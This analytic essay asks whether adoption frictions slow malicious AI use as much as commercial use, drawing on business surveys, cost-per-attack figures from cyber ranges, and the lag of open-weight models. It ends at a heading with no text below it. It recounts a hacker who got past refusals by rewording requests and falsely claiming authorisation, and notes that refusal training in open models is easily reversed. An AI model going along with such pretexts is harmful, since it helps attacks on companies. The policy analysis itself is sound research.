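# Do adoption frictions slow malicious uses of AI as much as commercial ones?

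## What has to happen between a capability and its use

Adoption frictions are whatever delays or discourages the use of an existing capability: its price, the skill it demands, the work of fitting it into a routine, the risk of a lawsuit or an arrest. Economists have long studied them in legitimate business, where they help explain why firms can take decades to benefit from a useful invention. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly asked what a model could help a criminal, an armed group or a hostile state to do. AI is a dual-use technology, and often the same model serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. If the frictions known from business also slow the harmful uses, societies have some time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the damage, but they may have very little if those frictions don't.

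Many threat models (accounts of who might do harm, and how) go directly from having a capability to using it. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" that begins when malicious actors gain access to a capability, continues with misuse and harm, and ends with consequences for the perpetrator and remedies for the victim. The chain has no step for the months a person might spend learning the tool, trying it out and deciding whether it beats the old method. Anderljung and Hazell built the chain to sort policies, not to forecast dates, but anyone who uses it as a forecast is assuming no delay between access and misuse.

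In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that a powerful model would lift a "disturbed loner" to the level of a trained virologist, and that among the many such people "sooner or later one of them will do it". He would bet against a biological attack the instant one becomes widely possible, but his concern extends over a few years and millions of people. He calls the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors choose to do the best objection to his worry. On hacking, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, goes further, claiming that attackers have "stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automate their operations" than defenders.

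### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), distinguishes four things that people tend to confuse. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is turning those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision by one person, group or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population.

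"AI as Normal Technology" argues that diffusion takes decades because people and institutions change slowly, even when the product is free and instantly available. Its main precedent is electricity. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factories gained little from the new motors until owners rebuilt the floor around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Economists call the rebuilt factory a complement, meaning something else a technology needs before it pays off.

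Plotted against time, the share of a population that has adopted a technology usually traces an S: a long flat start, a steep middle, and a slow finish as the last holdouts come round. Imitation alone can produce this shape. If people take up a tool after contact with someone who uses it, adoption spreads fastest when there are plenty of users and plenty of non-users to meet. The simplest equation for this is

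dF/dt = bF(1 − F)

where F is the share who have adopted and b is the strength of imitation. But the same shape can appear without any contact. Suppose that people differ in how much they would gain, that the cost falls year by year, and that each person adopts once the cost drops below their own gain. If most people's gains cluster around a middle value, the falling cost reaches a few enthusiasts first, then the crowd, then the stragglers.

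Both versions matter for misuse, because a small percentage of adopters early in the curve can still mean many attackers. With b at 0.5 a year, adoption takes about nine years to climb from 1% to 50%, and a chart would look almost flat for the first few. But in a population of 10,000 would-be attackers, 1% is already a hundred people. The imitation equation also can't be used to date the first user, because if F starts at zero, it stays there. In the falling-cost version, the first user is whoever stands to gain most, so the date depends on the most extreme person in the population rather than the typical one.

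### Three lags, and how to confuse them

An adoption lag is the time from when a capability becomes available to when its use reaches a stated level. Three levels matter for misuse. The lag to first use ends with one documented case, the lag to routine use ends when using the tool has become ordinary practice among attackers, and the lag to large-scale harm ends when damage is visible in aggregate figures, such as national fraud losses. The starting point must also be defined carefully, because a capability inside a laboratory is not yet available to a fraudster, and one behind a developer's safeguards (refusals, account bans, monitoring) is only partly available.

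Measuring one of these lags for criminals and a different one for businesses can make either group look faster. Comparing the first known AI-assisted break-in with a survey of how many companies have rebuilt their operations around AI makes criminals look years ahead. They look far behind if the comparison is instead between the absence of a jump in national crime losses and the 40% of American adults who had used generative AI by August 2024, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor discuss.

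Even within one fraud forum, the lag before members began discussing AI ranged from almost nothing to more than two years. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a discussion site on the anonymity network Tor, and searched them for AI terms. In the hacking community, monthly mentions rose 79-fold after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The first mention came 18 months after the release in the community about defrauding banks, and 27 months after it in the one about laundering the proceeds. By January 2026, the bank fraud community had produced three mentions in total and the laundering community five. The bank fraud community is about a tenth the size of the hacking one, but size doesn't explain the gap, because at the hackers' rate it would have produced roughly two mentions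 a month.

This is also a record of what people say, and someone may discuss a tool without ever using it, or use it daily without mentioning it. Criminals also hide what they do, a problem that business surveys mostly don't have. The first documented case may come well after the first real one, in which case the true lag is shorter than the record suggests. But security companies have an interest in presenting a small experiment as a major trend, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. That makes routine use look closer than it is.

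### When someone adopts

The choice facing a single fraudster, gang or firm has the same form. They adopt when the expected gain exceeds the costs:

G > P + L + I + C

G is the expected gain over the best method they already have. P is the price of access, L is the effort of learning to use the tool, and I is the effort of integrating it into everything else they do. C is the expected loss from failure or punishment, with each bad outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. A friction is anything that lowers G or raises a term on the right, and the lag for that person ends when the inequality first holds.

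G is easy to overstate because it includes only what the model adds to what a user could already do. A model that writes working malicious code offers little to someone who can already download such code. Hughes and colleagues make this point about cybercrime generally, where most people rely on scripts and templates that others wrote years ago, and where a new tool may cause more trouble than it saves. Laboratory demonstrations measure whether the model can do the task, but they provide much less information about G.

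L and I are also largely one-off, while the gain comes with every use. A spammer can spread a month of learning over a million messages, but someone planning a single attack has only one chance to make that month worthwhile.

Businesses and attackers probably differ most in C. A hospital that installs a faulty prediction tool answers for the patients it harms. The 2025 Knight Institute essay describes a widely sold sepsis-detection program that missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Fear of such errors, and the regulation that grew out of it, holds back medical AI for years at a time. A fraudster whose AI-written messages fail 99 times in 100 loses very little, because the errors fall on strangers. But the fraudster can go to prison for the message that works, and for some attacks a failure may kill the attacker or expose the plot. The formula doesn't determine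 whether businesses or attackers face the higher C. The answer will vary from one crime to another, partly because someone who is ready to die may give punishment no weight.

### From adoption to harm

Adoption is one factor among several in the damage. For any type of attack, harm per year is

H = N × a × k × s × d

where N is the number of people who want to carry out the attack, a the share of them who have adopted the tool, k the attempts each adopter makes in a year, s the success rate and d the damage per success. This is true by construction, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies numbers. The averages have to be those of the adopters, too. If the busiest fraudsters adopt first, 5% of the people may account for half of the attempts. And H includes harm that the same people would have done without AI. The added harm depends on uplift, the increase in what a person can do with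 AI over what the same person could do without it.

Adoption matters much more for some harms than for others. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 fraudsters, each makes 1,000 attempts a year, succeeds once in 1,000 tries and collects $2,000 per success. If 1% of them use AI, fraud with AI comes to $2 million a year. If 50% do, it comes to $100 million. Fraud with AI therefore causes large-scale harm only after many fraudsters adopt it. But if a single success could kill a million people, adoption hardly needs to spread for the expected harm to be large. The risk depends mainly on the chance that at least one person wants to carry out such an attack, uses AI to attempt it and succeeds.

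Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this calculation to lone attackers who might start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six parameters: how many people there are at each level of training, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance per year of such an epidemic without AI help. The estimate rises to about 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, if an AI system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza-like viruses and also helps with planning the attack. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates of 0.1% without AI help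 and 0.6% with it.

None of the six parameters is an adoption share. Righetti defines the laboratory threshold by the result of a randomised trial, in which researchers give participants the tool. The estimate allows for more attempts by doubling the rate at which less-trained people would try. But it doesn't separately account for people who could get help from AI but never seek it, distrust its answers, or soon give up. If only a tenth of would-be attackers used the tool, and they were otherwise like the rest, the added risk would be about a tenth as large. A defender of the model could fairly reply that these users would differ from the rest, because anyone determined enough to attempt an attack would look for every available aid. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

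### Do attackers skip the slow part?

Given how much Narayanan and Kapoor make of slow diffusion, it would be natural to suppose that they expect slow misuse for the same reason. They don't argue that. Their 2025 essay rests gradual economic impact on diffusion and then takes a different line on misuse. Whether a capability is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which is fraud by deceptive message. Safeguards inside the model are therefore brittle, and the main defences have to sit further along, in email filters, browser protections and checks on orders for biological materials. AI also helps the people who run those defences. At no point does the argument need criminals to be slow. (The essay leaves military AI out altogether.)

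In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the economic and safety arguments are largely different, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) came close to this position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He thought the "normal" view fitted the economic evidence well, then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026. They wrote that their labour-market argument rests on the speed of diffusion, while their misuse argument rests on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a capability and whether society builds up its resilience. An attacker, they wrote, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

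This concession frees attackers from only one friction, the reorganising of a large institution. They still face price, learning and failure. Biological attacks face further frictions because, according to the same reply, they still depend on materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no measurement of how fast attackers adopt AI. They need one less than their critics do, because on their view attackers could adopt quickly and still do limited damage if defenders kept up. But the defenders are often hospitals, schools and power companies, which do have to go through organisational adoption, so slow diffusion hinders defence and helps attackers.

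Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) reject the premise that attackers face little friction. In *Silicon den*, they treat cybercrime as entrepreneurship. A new type of crime needs the right preconditions and has to overcome barriers to entry. It then scales up or gets stuck at a bottleneck, meets defenders, and eventually saturates its market. On the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they compared the criminal's position to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its revenue.

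Hughes and colleagues apply this to AI and conclude that criminals work in a "far harsher" environment than legitimate technology firms. Criminals have no institutions to protect a promising idea while it matures, and they have reason to distrust one another, so reliable information spreads poorly. Police remove some skilled people, and well-paid legal jobs draw away others. The researchers therefore argue that new criminal methods take a long time to mature and that most experiments fail before they scale. Their own study of underground forums found little disruption so far. The one advantage they see for criminals is skill at adapting mature products that legitimate industry has already debugged. A gang that waits for the finished product avoids much of the trial and error, but it also has to wait out some of industry's own delay.

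The start-up comparison fits some attackers better than others. Hughes and colleagues study only the cybercrime underground, not serious organised crime or state hackers, and a lone attacker with a grievance is not trying to build a business at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark is about what an attacker needs to cause harm, which bears most directly on first use. Much of the apparent conflict goes away once the two claims are matched to different lags, but they still differ on routine use. If reorganisation is the main thing that slows large companies, small gangs should make AI part of their ordinary work well before those companies do, and at about the same time as small legitimate firms. If money, trust and reliable information matter more, the gangs should do so later than the small firms.

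## What slows businesses down

The speed at which attackers adopt AI is only meaningful in comparison with the speed at which businesses do. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, recommends the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey for measuring the share of American businesses that use AI. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million non-farm employers and splits them into six panels. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives questions once every twelve weeks for a year. In the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added a long supplement on AI, the response rate was about 10%, or about 117,000 businesses, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

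In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, 3.7% of businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the figure reached about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the share rose to about 18%. Allen found that, with the new wording, reported use rose by about half in professional services but more than doubled in manufacturing, probably because a factory that used AI for advertising but not in production could now answer yes. Because the two questions measure different things, their results shouldn't be joined into one curve.

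The share of all businesses using AI has kept growing under the new wording, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The old and new series both imply that b in the imitation equation above is about 0.5 a year. If that continued, half of American businesses would be using AI around the end of 2028. This is a rough extrapolation that assumes every business would eventually adopt AI.

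Large companies are more likely to use AI, which seems to count against the idea that reorganisation holds them back most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 33.5% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Every smaller group was between 21% and 24%. But a company with 5,000 employees has far more people and departments that might use AI, and it can answer yes if only one of them does. The smallest firms, with one to four employees, were slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. Allen notes that small firms are often young, and that other researchers have found younger firms to be active users.

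### Why other counts are higher

In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, paid for an AI product, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp counts any such payment during a month as adoption. It acknowledges in its *Business Spending Report* (2026) that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical businesses, which raises the figure. Its data also omit free tools and employees' personal accounts, which lowers it. A business that pays for AI may still use it very little. The median firm spends $11.38 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% spend about $7,450, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*.

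The consultancy McKinsey found an even higher figure. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and 89% reported that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Benaich points out that 36% of respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Such companies are a tiny fraction of all businesses. Only 44% of respondents reported that their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, and 37% attributed any profit to it.

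Weighting by employment explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Atlanta Fed and Census estimates of AI adoption. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives found that 78% of the American labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, while the Census figure was 18% of firms. More than half of employees work at the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 staff, so counting employees gives a higher figure. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose only to 32%. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think only of substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report that their companies use AI.

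Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, where 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89% reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. For businesses, then, the first-use lag was short, but the lag to a visible economic effect has not ended for most. Estimates of the routine-use lag depend heavily on the survey. A gang that once asked a chatbot for help is closer in depth of use to one of Ramp's $11 customers than to a company that runs its operations on AI.

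Even firms that report using AI tend to use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Workers used generative AI most often for writing and editing, and 66% of adopters used AI only to help with tasks, without replacing any or adding new ones. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) applies a stricter standard to the largest American companies. In 2025, 11% of them had integrated AI deeply into their processes and another 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services. The combined share was 5% in 2022.

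### Electric motors and old factories

The best-known account of the electricity precedent is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David that compares the two technologies. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but the gains to business were still hard to see in 1900, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*.

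In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with an equally large electric motor still had the shafts, the belts and a building designed around them. The larger gains came from putting a motor on each machine, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War and attribute it to the new kind of factory.

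Reorganisation caused only part of the delay. Electricity supplied only 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900, and 80% in 1930, so for much of the period most factories had not adopted it. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron assembled records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Damron links the delays in adoption to the need for improvements outside the factory, in electricity transmission and financial markets. People can use a chatbot without waiting for new power lines. A forecast that assumes AI will take the full forty years that electricity took therefore includes some delay that AI users, lawful or not, can avoid.

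Few AI adopters have redesigned their work around it yet. In the Census supplement, 64% reported changing nothing about the business to use AI, 15% trained existing staff, 15% built new workflows and about 1% hired anyone with AI skills, according to Tabarrok. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of their "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of profits to AI, had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits David's account, but there were only 92 high performers, and they judged their own results. Successful companies may also have more money to spend on redesign.

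### Integration, standards and approval

Businesses also have to connect AI to their existing data and software. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes this as expensive, because the data are spread across different vendors' tools, some of them old. Companies also want assurance that their designs won't leak to competitors. The statistical evidence is indirect. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of adoption studies, includes a study of French firms in which data security systems, IT training for staff and the collection of customer data through a website, all measured in 2018, predicted first-time AI adoption in 2020. Firms with those things may have been better run in other ways, and the study doesn't measure how long integration takes.

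Reliability standards also slow adoption. According to the manufacturing roadmap, engineering firms check designs through repeated reviews and certification milestones, and their engineers often abandon AI tools that don't fit this process. A design that is probably right isn't good enough, because customers will rely on it for years. Liability and regulation, which already hold back medical AI, account for some of this caution.

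Procurement adds further delay. Before a large company installs a tool, its staff may compare suppliers, negotiate a contract, check where the data go and find a budget. Similar checks before a change to working systems slow the installation of security patches. None of the surveys measures how long procurement takes. In *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the NC Department of Commerce reports that 22.6% of American businesses have employees who use AI for work, while 17.9% use it in a business function. The Department interprets the difference as a sign that employees are slightly ahead of their employers. But the question about employees covers six months and the one about the business covers two weeks, which could explain the difference without any delay in approval.

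Procurement may also be getting easier to avoid. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

Some employees are reluctant to use AI even when no rule prevents it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace, in which workers competed for contract extensions. They relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them using it, apparently because they feared looking unsure of their own judgement. By the experiment's benchmark, this visibility prevented one in four potentially successful collaborations between a worker and the AI.

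### What firms give as their reasons

The Census supplement asked businesses why they had no plans to use AI in the next six months. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that 63% of these businesses in North Carolina, where results closely track the national ones, said AI was not applicable to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, about 22% privacy or security, 7% cost, and 6% a lack of skilled staff; businesses could give more than one answer. The NC Department of Commerce also lists 13% who thought the technology was not mature enough, but its summary has no figure for liability or procurement.

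In the adoption inequality, "not applicable" means that G, the gain over the existing method, is close to zero. That may be correct for a roofing company, but a business that knows little about AI may also misjudge whether AI applies to it. Either way, these firms never reached the stage where a lawyer or purchasing department could stop them.

This makes the survey a poor guide to the later frictions. Firms learn how hard it is to integrate AI into their operations, or how their insurer views it, only when they try, and the Bureau put this question to firms that weren't planning to. For example, 7% of these firms in North Carolina called AI too expensive, while about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use. A subscription is cheap, but a company that runs coding agents all day can spend a lot.

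Smaller surveys do measure how often regulation is a barrier, but their evidence is weak. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked 38 non-users for their reasons. About 23% named a lack of skills or time, 21% had no need for the tools, and 19% found them not good enough. Only 10%, or roughly four people, named regulation or company policy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Decision-Making Process* (2025), 24% of respondents named legal and regulatory issues among the barriers they had met. Neither figure shows how many months these barriers delay adoption.

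### More code, few more releases

Businesses have adopted AI most intensively in software, which also has the best evidence on what happens after adoption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It compares what each developer did after taking up an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did from the same calendar week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

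Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases, meaning versions packaged for users, by 30%. The gap was even wider between lines of code and releases, which agents that work alongside developers increased by 741% and 20% respectively.

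Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and any value below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. For a single stage at which both inputs carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

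Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code arriving from the stage before, H is human effort and Y is what comes out, with everything starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are chosen for illustration, but any fixed weights lead to some ceiling of this kind.

Releasing more software also doesn't guarantee that people will use more of it. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which could account for some of the benefit. Developers chose when to adopt AI coding tools, so some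 may have started using them just as a busy project began. The researchers checked for this by looking for differences before adoption and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

### Which frictions could apply to attackers

Frictions that would remain even if a firm could ignore the law, its customers and its auditors may also slow attackers, while the others probably don't. For example, a hard-to-use model would still be hard to use, but the firm could skip contract review. Concerns about reliability would partly remain, since a fraud still has to work. Some of the human work after the code is written would also remain, because a criminal can skip a colleague's review but still has to get paid.

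Evidence from businesses can help identify frictions that might also slow attackers, but we can't estimate the attackers' lag by subtracting business-only frictions from the commercial lag. Business-only frictions are the least well measured, and they overlap in time, as when a company trains its staff while its lawyers read the contract. Attackers also have frictions of their own.

| Friction | Evidence from businesses | Exists only because a firm must be lawful, reliable and accountable? |
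|---|---|---|
| Little gain over the existing method | 63% of non-planners in North Carolina answered "not applicable" | No |
| Price | 7% of the same firms; about 20% of McKinsey respondents reported limits on use | No |
| Knowledge and skill | 22% of non-planners lacked knowledge, 6% skilled staff | No |
| Data and system integration | Existing data systems predict adoption; no measure of the delay | No, but many tasks need little of it |
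| Reorganisation | Decades for electricity; 64% of AI adopters changed nothing | No, but it should weigh less on small groups |
| Human work at later stages | Commits up 180%, releases up 30% | Partly: review can go, other steps remain |
| Reliability standards | 13% of non-planners thought AI not mature enough | Partly: the attack still has to work |
| Privacy and data security | 22% of non-planners | Partly: attackers have their own secrets to protect |
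| Liability and regulation | 10% and 24% in two small surveys | Yes, though attackers risk punishment instead |
| Procurement and internal approval | No measurement | Yes |

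## Getting access: price, open models and safeguards

Businesses and attackers can buy access to capable AI models from the same companies at the same list prices, so price should delay them about equally. Attackers can also use stolen accounts or buy from illicit resellers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that some were using resold access in autumn 2026. But developers aim refusals and account bans at attackers, and lawful customers mostly run into them by mistake.

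### The cost of an attempt

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt at a range using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download.

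If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, an attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, so a success costs c/s.

| Success rate | At $85 per attempt | At $46 | At $1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $850 | $460 | $12 |
| 1% | $8,500 | $4,600 | $119 |
| 0.1% | $85,000 | $46,000 | $1,190 |

These success rates are hypothetical, and a cheaper model will often have a lower one. A DeepSeek attempt costs about a seventieth as much as an Opus attempt, so it is better value only if it succeeds more than a seventieth as often. A low price doesn't help if the model can't finish the task, and on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time. But on shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek.

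The best models now succeed far more often than the table assumes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At $85 per attempt, that would be about $280 per success. A harder range followed in December, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

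AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so these prices apply to an attacker who meets no refusals. They also leave out the work of choosing a victim and turning the break-in into money. The formula c/s holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success, but a company that notices the first attack may block later ones.

Spending more on each attempt also raises its chance of success. In another set of tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a $10 attempt works 10% of the time and each doubling adds five points. A $20 attempt then works 15% of the time and a $40 attempt 20%, but the cost per success rises from $100 to $133 and then $200. A criminal with thousands of interchangeable victims would therefore do better with many cheap attempts, while a spy who needs to get into one particular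 network has reason to pay for expensive ones.

### Can a small cost deter a criminal?

An attacker breaks even when the cost of an attempt equals the success rate multiplied by the takings from a success. The hypothetical fraudsters described earlier succeed once in 1,000 attempts and collect $2,000, so they break even at $2 per attempt. A gang that breaks into companies, succeeds once in 100 attempts and collects $500,000 breaks even at $5,000. If refusals and replacement accounts add $3 to the cost of every attempt, the fraudsters lose money, but the gang's profits barely change.

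Safeguards can be worth having even if a determined person can get past them. Crimes that depend on volume tend to have thin margins, so a little extra work may be enough to make them unprofitable. Complaints on criminal forums about AI refusals suggest that safeguards add at least some work.

Safeguards should do more against crimes that use a model continuously than against those that need it once. A fraudster who needs one good template has to get past the safeguards only once, but one who needs the model to answer every victim individually has to keep an account open, and each ban interrupts the fraud.

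Some evidence from outside AI suggests that even temporary disruption hinders criminals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reviews Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that criminals use to spread malicious software. One of those services, Bumblebee, returned within five months of being disrupted in May 2024. But the security company Proofpoint observed that criminals had to spend time rebuilding their methods after the takedowns, and that sellers became warier of new customers. A banned AI account is much easier to replace than a criminal network, so a ban probably has less effect.

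The opposing argument is that safeguards don't stop anyone who persists. Uren describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, a security firm, received a copy of the hacker's working files, which covered more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, claimed to be authorised and carried on. The hacker was also inexpert enough to edit a résumé, with full name and education, on the same compromised server that launched the attacks.

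Ten flags in 1,000 sessions is very little friction, but this is a single case, and it was discovered because the attacks worked. When people gave up after a refusal, there was no attack to investigate. A developer's records show the refusal, but not whether the person then abandoned the crime or moved to another model.

Uren doesn't conclude that the safeguards were badly made. Requests from a contracted security tester and from a criminal look much alike, as do requests for marketing and phishing emails. A developer could refuse more requests, but many of the people refused would be defenders.

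In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" but considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can switch to models that run outside the developer's control. The OALABS case suggests that even an unsophisticated user may not need to switch.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run the model without the developer's supervision. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, screen requests with separate programs, ban customers or withdraw the model, but it can't enforce any of these measures once the parameters are public. A downloaded copy keeps its training to refuse requests, but AISI notes that users can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and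 DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused requests, and the refusals hardly slowed the testers.

Open models therefore limit how much safeguards can hinder an attacker, who can switch to an open model whenever that would take less money and effort than getting past a hosted model's safeguards. If no open model can do the job yet, safeguards can still delay the attack until one can.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures that delay by counting the days from when a public proprietary model first scored as high as an open model to when the open model's parameters became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. It was only 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model was available. Estimates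 of the lag therefore depend partly on how recent the last major release was.

Two other general measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with that of earlier proprietary models. On 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that require an expert, it matched models from four months earlier. On the ranges, which require a long chain of steps, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, but a real break-in is more like a range than a short task.

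AISI also warned that the lag might not hold after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a proprietary model from September 2026 on Raschka's index. But the index measures general ability, so it is weak evidence of whether open models have caught up in hacking.

An attacker who downloads a model also needs hardware that can run it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The attacker can rent suitable machines or pay a company that hosts open models, but that company can monitor and ban customers too.

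Many crimes don't need a model of that size. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated the computing needed for disinformation, deceptive emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of these campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for even the upper estimates. Puri measured whether the hardware could produce the material, and acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for the campaigns to succeed. Puri also found that common business and research uses, such as recommendation engines and protein-structure prediction, needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so hardware is a smaller obstacle to these attackers than to many lawful users.

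### Removing dangerous material from training

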